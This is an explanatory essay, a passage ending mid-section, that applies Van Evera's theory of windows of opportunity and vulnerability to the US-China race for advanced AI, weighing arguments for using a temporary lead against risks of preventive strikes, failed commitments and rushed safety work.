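# Does a temporary lead in AI create a window that should be used before it closes?

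## Van Evera's theory of windows, and who the declining state is in AI

Window theory is a hypothesis in international relations about why wars start, and why they start when they do. According to the theory, a state that expects to lose ground to a rival has a reason to act early, because in a few years it may be unable to win or defend what it can today. The time before the decline is the "window". Stephen Van Evera developed the idea in detail in *Causes of War* (1999) and tested it against history.

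Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote before the debate over AI, but similar reasoning has since entered arguments over AI policy, mostly about the United States and China. One argument is that if the United States leads and China will soon catch up, Washington should use its lead while it lasts. In a darker version, China comes to fear that the American lead will be permanent and acts to prevent that.

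### The hypothesis

Van Evera claims that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. He distinguishes two kinds of window. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state can still gain something that it will later be too weak to gain. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is, or is about to become, exposed to a rival because its relative power is falling. A window can be both if the state expects to fall from dominance to helplessness.

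Windows can last years or weeks, and Germany in 1914 saw one of each. Russia planned to finish a large military buildup by 1917, which gave Germany about three years. Germany could also mobilize its army a month faster than Russia, but it would lose that advantage within weeks once Russia began mobilizing.

"Declining state" and "rising state" refer to the direction of change in relative power. The strongest state in the world is declining if a rival is gaining on it, and the rival is rising even while it is weaker. The declining state would rather have any war early, while the rising state would rather delay it until the shift is complete. This one-sided incentive to fight now separates preventive war, begun to avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position, from preemptive war, begun to gain a first-move advantage that gives both sides an incentive to attack.

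If the rising state wants peace as much as the declining state wants war, the two pressures should cancel out, because the rising state could offer the declining one a good deal. Much of the theory is an attempt to explain why such deals fail.

### Seven ways a window leads to war

The most direct mechanism is preventive war. Japan's general staff recommended war with Russia in 1903, arguing that such a favorable opportunity would never return, and Japan attacked the next year. In July 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, said that Germany would never again have such a good chance, because France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies.

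Van Evera's second mechanism is riskier diplomacy, in which a state that dislikes the idea of war still takes more risks of causing one. His example is the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who wanted to crush Serbia in 1914 and accepted that this might bring in Russia and France, because he thought a war then would be better than a war one or two years later. In Van Evera's reading, Bethmann Hollweg thought the window was too small to justify starting a general war but large enough to justify risking one. Some Germans also argued that the crisis would test Russia, because if it fought over Serbia, it would have fought sooner or later anyway.

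The third mechanism is what political scientists call a commitment problem, a framing Van Evera credits to James Fearon. A rising state can promise to behave well after it has grown stronger, but by then nobody will be able to enforce the promise. This can prevent a settlement that both sides would otherwise accept. Arab leaders in the 1930s doubted the value of an accord with the Zionists partly because they expected the Zionists to break it once Jewish numbers and power in Palestine had grown. An agreement that froze the balance of power would avoid the problem, but diplomats usually can't control the forces that shift power.

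Windows also make everyone expect war, and that expectation is dangerous in itself. Under the simple version of the theory, Russia should have stalled in 1914 because it was the rising state, but it mobilized early. General Nicholas Janushkevich, the chief of the Russian general staff, later explained that Russian leaders believed Germany wanted war before Russia's armaments program was complete, and feared disaster if they waited.

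Fifth, rising states hide their grievances to avoid provoking an attack while they are weak. Hitler gave speeches about peace in 1933, and in 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted that Germany had passed through the danger zone by keeping its opponents unsure of its aims. The concealment delayed the coalition against Germany. Van Evera thinks it also misled the Germans, who might have curbed their aims if they had known from the start that they would face the United States.

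The sixth mechanism is haste. Stalin wanted bases in Finland before Germany could turn east, and in 1939 he broke off talks and attacked before the Finns realized that refusal meant war. Van Evera contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when there was a little more time. For the first three days, most American policymakers found the case for an air strike compelling. They developed the idea of a naval quarantine on the fourth day, and took another week to see the promise in an American pledge not to invade Cuba, the formula that ended the crisis.

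Danger remains even if power shifts without a war. The risen state wants privileges to match its new power, while the declined state fears that each concession will invite another demand. Germany's claim to a larger empire before the First World War is the standard example. In his 2018 teaching notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera attributes the point to the political scientist Robert Gilpin and concludes that windows can make rising states aggressive too.

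A shift in power does not automatically lead to war. Two states with few disputes have little reason to fight over it, and a declining state can look for allies, build up its own strength, or use its window to bargain. For example, two panels advised President Eisenhower to settle with the Soviet Union while the United States still held nuclear superiority. Van Evera accepts that such cases exist, but finds far more in which windows coincided with policies that risked war.

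### When a shift in power opens no window

A large change in relative strength does not always create a window. Suppose the ratio of forces between two states swings from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker can conquer with less than a 2:1 advantage, the swing reverses which state can conquer the other. If conquest takes a 3:1 advantage, neither state can conquer the other before or after the swing. Van Evera concludes that in the second case there is no window, and so no reason to use one.

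An earlier article, *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), contains the same example with 1.5:1 as the lower threshold. It adds that where conquest is easy, force is a more practical way to stop a decline, because the declining state can overrun its rising rival. Easy conquest therefore makes waiting more dangerous and attacking more promising. Whether a lead creates a window depends on what the leader could do with it and what the rival could do after catching up.

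### Japan, Germany and the American lead of 1950–54

Van Evera looks for the seven mechanisms in three cases instead of testing the main hypothesis directly, because a direct test would mean measuring windows across all of history.

Japan in 1941 fits the theory well. Its naval planners expected the ratio of their fleet to the American one to fall from 70 percent late that year to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. An American oil embargo would exhaust Japan's stocks within two years. Japan's leaders went to war in a great hurry against a country with ten times their industrial power, and the top policy group seems never to have seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

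The German case, from 1933 to 1945, tests window theory against ideology as competing explanations. Hitler's writings pointed east, toward the Soviet Union, but in May 1940 he attacked in the west. By 1937–38 Germany was outspending Britain and France together by about two to one on arms, an advantage sure to fade once those countries mobilized their larger industries. Van Evera takes this as evidence for window theory. But Britain and France had a waning superiority over Germany in 1933–35 and never considered preventive war, which is awkward for the theory. Van Evera answers that they badly underestimated German aggressiveness and so did not expect to fight a recovered Germany. That is plausible, but it means that a window has little effect until a government believes both that it is declining and that the decline will hurt.

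The United States in the early 1950s is the closest match to the question about AI, because it gained a lead that its own officials expected to lose. In 1950 they thought the country was dangerously weak against the Soviet Union, though Van Evera suspects they exaggerated. Defense spending then rose from $13.1 billion (4.6 percent of national product) in 1950 to $46.6 billion (12.8 percent) in 1954.

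Drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Van Evera describes how American policy hardened across several regions as the buildup took effect. In February 1951 Secretary of State Dean Acheson opposed a general advance into North Korea because it risked a wider war for which the country was not ready, but from that August the United States lifted the restraints on its policy in Korea. American plans for 1950–51 ruled out a military probe if the Soviets cut the roads to Berlin, but the 1952 plans included one. In September 1953 Eisenhower asked his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best available moment. In June 1954 the joint chiefs of staff argued for pressing demands on Moscow while atomic superiority lasted. Soviet policy moved the opposite way, from belligerence in 1950–51 to caution from 1952.

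But the United States did not start a preventive war. Van Evera counts this as a failed test and says it shows the limits of the theory. The main reason he gives for American restraint is that the country's superiority was going to fade into parity, not inferiority, so officials had little fear that waiting would endanger its sovereignty. Some also took the softer Soviet line after Stalin's death as a sign that war was avoidable. A preventive war would have brought heavy losses, and the allies would have disapproved. Van Evera concludes that under such conditions windows can lead states to risk war, but not to start it.

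### False windows and the critics

Van Evera estimates that perhaps ten of the wars he discusses would not have started without a window or a belief in one. In the MIT notes he writes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". He judges that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that began them. Germany's window in 1914 was unreal, and Japan's in 1941 was large but not large enough to make an attack worthwhile. He lists some successes, including Japan in 1904 and Israel in 1967, but more often the attacker brought on the ruin it was trying to avoid. Bismarck called this committing suicide for fear of death. Van Evera leaves open the question of why leaders keep seeing windows that aren't there.

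Critics doubt that even perceived windows matter so much. In a review of the book, Allan Stam (2001) found that Van Evera succeeded in framing hypotheses but was "not so successful" in testing them. The complaint is fair, since Van Evera picked cases partly for their large windows, real or perceived, and two of the three ended in world war. Such cases can show how windows affect policymakers, but not how often a window closes without war.

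Other scholars question the direction of the effect. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler suggested in 1980 that rising states are more likely than declining ones to start wars during a power shift. Van Evera also lists Richard Ned Lebow among the skeptics, for the article *Windows of Opportunity* (1984). Lebow later assembled a data set of wars since 1648 and reported, in *The Past and Future of War*, that rising, great and dominant powers have rarely fought mainly for security or material interest, and far more often for standing. Lebow also found no support for rationalist theories of war, which include Fearon's commitment problem. If that is right, the quarrel over privilege after a power shift may deserve more attention than the calculations states make before it.

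### Who is declining in AI?

To apply the theory to AI, one first has to decide which state is declining. That depends on what will happen to the lead, so today's ranking is not enough to tell.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers both a decisive advantage in AI and a short-lived one. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI, and capability rises rapidly. This could quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. The paper also discusses the possibility, which it attributes to other analysts, that espionage makes any advantage short-lived.

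If the lead is fleeting, the leader is the declining state, however far ahead it is today, and it has a window of opportunity. Leopold Aschenbrenner treated the lead as this kind of temporary advantage in 2024, when he advised the United States to stay well ahead and be ready to use part of its lead to improve safety. The closest of Van Evera's cases is the United States in the 1950s, when its slide into parity led to tougher policy but not a preventive war. The AI case is similar because a follower that copies the leader's methods catches up but does not necessarily overtake it. The leader would be in a worse position if it expected the follower to overtake it, because it would then also have a window of vulnerability.

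Suppose instead that the leader's AI helps it build better AI faster than anyone else can follow. The follower is then the declining state, even if its own systems improve every month, and it faces a window of vulnerability. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have this situation in mind when they warn, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), that the pursuit of superintelligence could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the danger is smaller if the rivals believe they can still win the race.

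The leader in this second situation also has the rising state's difficulty making believable promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how the United States might persuade adversaries that it would not trample them if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate all rivals. It suggests that merely raising their confidence in this might be enough to prevent a preventive war. But the commitment problem remains, because adversaries would have to believe today in restraint that they could not enforce later.

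The force-ratio example is relevant to both situations. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its missile submarines or building a leak-proof missile defense. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, AI is closer to the 3:1 world, at least for the survival of nuclear-armed states, and a large shift in capability might open only a small window or none.

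Governments will have trouble judging how the balance of power in AI is shifting. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Washington could conclude that its lead is about to disappear while Beijing concludes that the same lead is about to become permanent, so each would see itself as the declining state. Similarly, Van Evera writes that Britain and France both leaned toward war between 1754 and 1756 partly because each saw power shifting to the other. His theory assumes that the rising state wants delay, but if Washington and Beijing both think they are declining, neither has that reason to wait.

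## The case for using the lead while it lasts

The case for acting during a temporary AI lead rests on four premises, and each supports a different part of the conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will give the state that has it decisive power over states that don't. A lead in AI is therefore worth far more effort than a lead in an ordinary weapon.
2. The leader is ahead only for now, so waiting has a cost.
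3. Action during the lead can make it last or secure a settlement, so the leader has something useful to do with the time.
4. Losing the lead to a hostile state would be disastrous, so the leader should accept costs and risks that it would normally refuse.

The argument needs all of its premises. If the lead would last anyway, there is no hurry, and if the leader can neither prolong it nor trade it for something, hurrying is pointless. The premises come from writers on AI, not from Van Evera, and none of them mentions war.

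### How a short lead could be decisive

"The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the fullest version of the argument. His example of decisive power is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The Iraqis had also dug in, and dislodging an entrenched army normally takes a 3:1 or 5:1 advantage in manpower. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. If AI could lower the ratio needed for victory in the same way, the world would resemble Van Evera's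 example in which conquest is easy and a swing in power does open a window.

Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. The arithmetic is loose, since at ten years of progress per year, only the longer end of that range matches the Gulf War gap. But he thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, even a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superhuman systems might be decisive on their own, for example if they could hack and shut down a less advanced military.

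The obvious weakness in the Gulf War comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner, among others, thinks AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent, for example with factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, or tiny drones that sabotage launchers. Oscar Delaney sets out the opposing case in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss some of it, perhaps dozens of warheads. Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let the leader get its way with almost no harm to itself. A leader that would win but lose several cities is much less powerful than the Gulf War comparison suggests.

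The idea that a short lead could be decisive goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares the usual lag in a technology race with the length of a "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies. The Soviet Union trailed the United States by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. For satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, the gap between the two countries was only one to four months. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

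Between these extremes, the result depends on when progress speeds up. In one of Bostrom's examples, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence at month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the point of self-improvement until month 15. By then the leader could have disabled the follower's project.

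Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a decisive lead was possible even without a sudden acceleration. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many competing projects, but would run 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years. He argued that a project could hold such a lead by hiding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones. Spies would not necessarily prevent this, since the Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance of one project gaining a decisive advantage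 in such a world at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the lead lasts three years. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same lead lasts less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need ten times as many secret ideas, which is very hard if most discoveries are public.

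Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive. He also thinks a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. But he no longer thinks a leader has a good chance of keeping such a lead while everyone speeds up. This weakens the premise that action now can make the lead last, unless the leader does much of the world's research itself and keeps it secret.

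### Keeping a lead that rivals can copy

Aschenbrenner also worries most about secrecy. He described two ways China could catch up, one of which was to build more. In 2024 he judged that China could already make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two to three times the American cost for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips would, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. So far, chips have been a bigger obstacle than he expected. In *2028* (2026), the AI company Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

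The other route was theft. Aschenbrenner thought that better algorithms might soon give American labs as much of an advantage as having a data center ten or even a hundred times larger. But he considered the labs' security so poor that China could steal the key methods, which he said someone could explain in an hour's phone call. Worse, China could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With a copy of an AI that does AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and if it were less cautious, it might reach superintelligence first.

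Aschenbrenner calls this a disaster because superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. A ruler with perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. He writes that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends, and bases his argument on the risk. This is a good reason not to fall behind, but it does not show that parity would be a disaster. To show that, he argues separately that two countries racing side by side would both abandon caution.

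Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed keeping the lead by denying China chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, both countries would have such systems, and China might move ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, though he was unsure for how long. Because AI can help to build better AI, he thought a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", but he did not estimate how likely this was. He said the aim was to stop authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share AI's benefits in science and medicine.

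Amodei's timing is a clear example of window reasoning. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but called that almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. By May 2026 Anthropic was writing of a "window of opportunity to lock in that lead", meaning a lead of 12 to 24 months. It estimated at the time that American models were at least several months ahead. Anthropic sells AI models, so it would gain commercially from restrictions on Chinese competitors. It also expects the race to continue with no finish line. If so, the leader couldn't lock in its lead permanently and would have to keep renewing it.

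### Three ways to use a lead

A country can use a lead in AI to extend it to dominance, to take more time over safety, or to bargain with rivals. Aschenbrenner proposes some of each, but not an attack. He argues that the United States should secure its labs, build the big data centers at home and widen its lead to about two years. During the intelligence explosion, it might then stop for six months to make sure its systems are safe, or move much of its computing power from improving AI to making it trustworthy. Once an American victory is clear, the United States would offer China and other rivals a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His precedent is the nuclear bargain in which states received help with civilian nuclear technology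 in return for not building weapons.

Whether the leader can be cautious and still dominate depends on the size of its lead. If the United States has a two-year lead and delays for six months, it is still 18 months ahead, which could be decisive by Aschenbrenner's estimates. If its lead is two months, the same delay would put it four months behind. He expects that the United States would not pause at all with so small a lead, and would race to systems far smarter than humans with no margin for safety. In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead, so a six-month pause would let the follower catch up, and both would reach strong superintelligence at month 18.

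The delay Aschenbrenner describes would also come in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when each month of lead is worth the most. Nobody can know beforehand whether six months will be enough. A leader could use up that time without solving the safety problem, then face the same choice again with a smaller lead.

Slowing the rival down partly resolves the conflict between extending a lead and using it for safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months of it on safety. He acknowledged that accelerating to get further ahead leaves less time to be careful, and saw export controls as a way to widen the gap without losing that time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) likewise called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan,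 2026), the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, extra computing power increasingly means extra AI researchers and workers, so the country could give up some months now and make up for them later. This makes caution seem much less risky than it does when Aschenbrenner measures the lead in months. But the argument depends on export controls. If they fail during the slowdown, the United States will have lost its advantage in chips as well as the months it gave up.

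Aschenbrenner thinks an early arms control treaty would be unstable, because each side will be tempted to cheat if a lead of a few months is decisive. Arms control was safer in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater could not gain much. He therefore wants to wait to negotiate until the United States is clearly winning. But by then the United States would struggle to make its promise of noninterference credible. Delaney suggests that it could build a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments into its AI systems, though it might be reluctant to limit itself this way.

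The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a discouraging precedent. Bostrom describes how some intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to launch or threaten a first strike while it alone had the bomb. The US government instead tried to bargain, offering in the Baruch Plan of 1946 to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency. No great power could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union would be outvoted and refused.

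Caution and bargaining are more compatible with each other than either is with dominance, because an agreement that slows both countries lets the leader be careful without losing ground. Kokotajlo has moved in this direction. On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he discussed "AI 2040", a plan he co-wrote for delaying superintelligence, in which the United States and China are highly open with each other about their AI research.

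A plan to extend the lead to dominance also depends on the rival not attacking in the meantime, and Aschenbrenner concedes that it may. He writes that "at least initially, the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and sees a real chance of a world war. In a footnote he explains that states will have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's data centers during the limited window before someone pulls irreversibly ahead. In Van Evera's terms, such a strike would be preventive. Aschenbrenner hopes that a deal would prevent these last-ditch attacks, but he would offer it only once the United States was clearly winning, when most of that window would already have passed.

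## The case that racing through the window creates the danger

Aschenbrenner accepts the risk of a first strike in order to stay ahead. Critics of racing think the risk is too high. They argue that a country rushing to use its lead gives rivals a reason to attack, that rivals will not believe its promises of restraint, and that the rush leaves too little time for safety work and diplomacy.

### Attacks before the lead becomes permanent

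*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from racing advocates' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival will see the leader's project as a threat to its own survival. It might risk a limited attack on the project, betting that neither side would let the fighting become nuclear.

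Katzke and Futerman find only three ways a leader could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing. The leader might keep the project secret, but the data centers, power use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. This last point is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a lead long enough to let the United States pause would also be the most likely to provoke an attack.

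Better security has a similar drawback. If China can't keep up by stealing American methods, force becomes more attractive.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are less alarmed. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organization, looks at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four main variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*:

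- what kind of shift in the balance of power a state expects
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- how much they would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, including a rival that would make excessive demands once it was stronger

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

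Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Most of the debate is about a desperate follower, but a leader that has AGI and expects to lose its monopoly is a declining state in Van Evera's sense. It could therefore be tempted to attack because it believes its lead is temporary.

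### When a strike would pay

An invented example shows how RAND's variables interact. Suppose a rival keeps 0.40 of what is at stake if the two countries stay level, but only 0.05 if the leader pulls away. A strike reduces the rival's share by 0.15 and has a probability *s* of keeping the countries level. The rival thinks that without a strike, the leader would pull away with probability *x*.

The strike helps only if the leader would have pulled away and the strike works. In that case it saves the rival 0.35, the difference between 0.40 and 0.05. Striking therefore pays when *s* × *x* × 0.35 is greater than 0.15. Changing the cost gives other thresholds:

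| Cost of the strike | Chance that it works | How likely the leader must be to pull away for a strike to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | more than 43% |
| 0.15 | 50% | more than 86% |
| 0.02 | 50% | more than 11% |
| 0.35 | any | a strike never pays |

None of these numbers is an estimate, but they suggest why Burdette and Demelash can take the danger seriously and still think war unlikely. An open attack on a nuclear power could be extremely harmful to the attacker, which would have to be fairly sure both that it was about to lose everything and that force would help. But deniable sabotage that risks little can be worth trying even if the threat is doubtful and the attempt will probably fail.

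People who favor using the lead can also reply that China may not want to strike. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology than they do. It would then have more interest in spying on American labs than in disrupting them. Mueller also thinks American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to deter large attacks, though not subtle or ambiguous ones.

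This is a good reply, but Beijing may be calm because it doubts that being first is decisive. If it is right, the United States has less reason to race. If it is wrong, it could change its mind as AI improves, perhaps after listening to Americans who say that being first is decisive.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because each state knows this, none should try.

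Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how this might work. States would watch each other's projects and say which activities they would not tolerate, above all fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. They would respond to violations with milder measures first. Over time, agreed inspections could supplement spying. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is believable because the largest data centers are hard to protect, most labs have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

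Several RAND researchers disagree. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarizes the criticism that he and two colleagues made:

- Neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
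- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it, so the threat gives each side a reason to hurry.

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say a threat does not need a precise trigger, and point out that vague American warnings seem to have deterred cyberattacks on the power grid. They also expect the step from autonomous research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to act.

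They are right that the temptation to sabotage would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM, but this does not show that organizing it into a doctrine would make it safer. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. A state that can't monitor its rival well has to choose between acting on false alarms and acting too late. The RAND critics also point out that a state that stops its program under threat loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going.

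### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

If rivals could trust the leader not to abuse its advantage, they would have no need to attack. The obstacle to such trust is the commitment problem, which James Fearon analyzed in the 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

In the invented example, suppose the leader is certain to pull away and a strike is certain to work. The rival gets 0.25 by striking, which is its 0.40 at parity minus the 0.15 it loses by striking. Both sides would prefer a settlement that gives the rival 0.30, because the leader would keep 0.70 instead of the 0.60 it would get at parity. But once it had pulled away, the leader could cut the rival's share to 0.05. The rival expects this and strikes, although both sides would have been better off with the settlement.

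*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, identifies two problems that make this worse in AI. First, superintelligence might bring gains so large that any penalty for breaking a promise would seem trivial, so an aggressive government could act restrained until it was dominant and then do as it liked. Second, a government's sincere intentions might not last, because a successor might not share them and power itself might change what leaders want.

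Public pledges are weak because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Patell and Guest think it would be better to change what the United States could gain by breaking its word, or to make it very hard to threaten another country's survival. But these measures are technically difficult, and their costs might be politically unacceptable.

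The rival does not have to trust the promise completely, though. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that the leader will pull away, and a strike that is certain to work would lower its own payoff by 0.15. Striking is the better choice, because 60 percent is above the 43 percent threshold. But if the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a dominant leader would keep its promise and leave it with 0.40, the chance that it ends up with only 0.05 falls to 42 percent. That is below the threshold, so striking is no longer the better choice. Patell and Guest add that if rivals expect to catch up eventually, they need to trust the leader only until then.

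Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House volume offers a different reason for hope, because he doubts that AGI would let any country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the weaker side can still raise the bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war. If nuclear weapons would let the rival in the example keep 0.30 even after the leader pulled away, the rival would lose only 0.10 by not striking, less than the 0.15 it would lose by striking.

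Fearon's argument also removes much of the reason for racing, and governments will be reassured by it only if they believe it. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Fearon warns that states might respond to doubts about their nuclear deterrents with new arms racing, which could itself be dangerous.

### Would a treaty hold?

Aschenbrenner expects states to cheat on an early arms control treaty, but Katzke and Futerman think this misjudges what states want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. They think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it expects the other to, because even the winner of a race could end up at war, lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy.

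They illustrate this with a table of payoffs, but two of its entries appear to be swapped, because cooperation is always the better choice in the printed version. If the entries are corrected to match the text, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is more than one in nine. With these payoffs, inspections could support a treaty even if they were far from perfect.

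The result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that expected to win, keep control of its AI and then dictate a good settlement might put that payoff above 10, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how this could happen. A government will build superintelligence if it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. So the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is more about how dangerous winning would be than about how well inspections would work.

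Inspection would still be difficult. Katzke and Futerman think outsiders could spot a superintelligence project by its huge data centers and tell it apart from ordinary civilian AI. They admit this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier work they rely on, are more pessimistic about inspecting AI in general. In the Perry World House volume, they argue that AI's military and civilian uses are so alike and so intertwined that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. The companies pursuing superintelligence also sell AI to the public, which makes Katzke and Futerman's distinction harder to draw.

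### What haste does to safety and diplomacy

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive lead and a high risk of losing control have the same cause. To overwhelm every rival, a leader's AI would probably have to improve too quickly for anyone to match. Progress that fast would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones. A race adds to the risk by drawing people and computing power away from safety. It would also encourage secrecy, leaving a few people in charge of a system powerful enough to threaten their own country's government.

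RAND's exercises offer some evidence of how officials might behave under this pressure. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president after learning that China was starting a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

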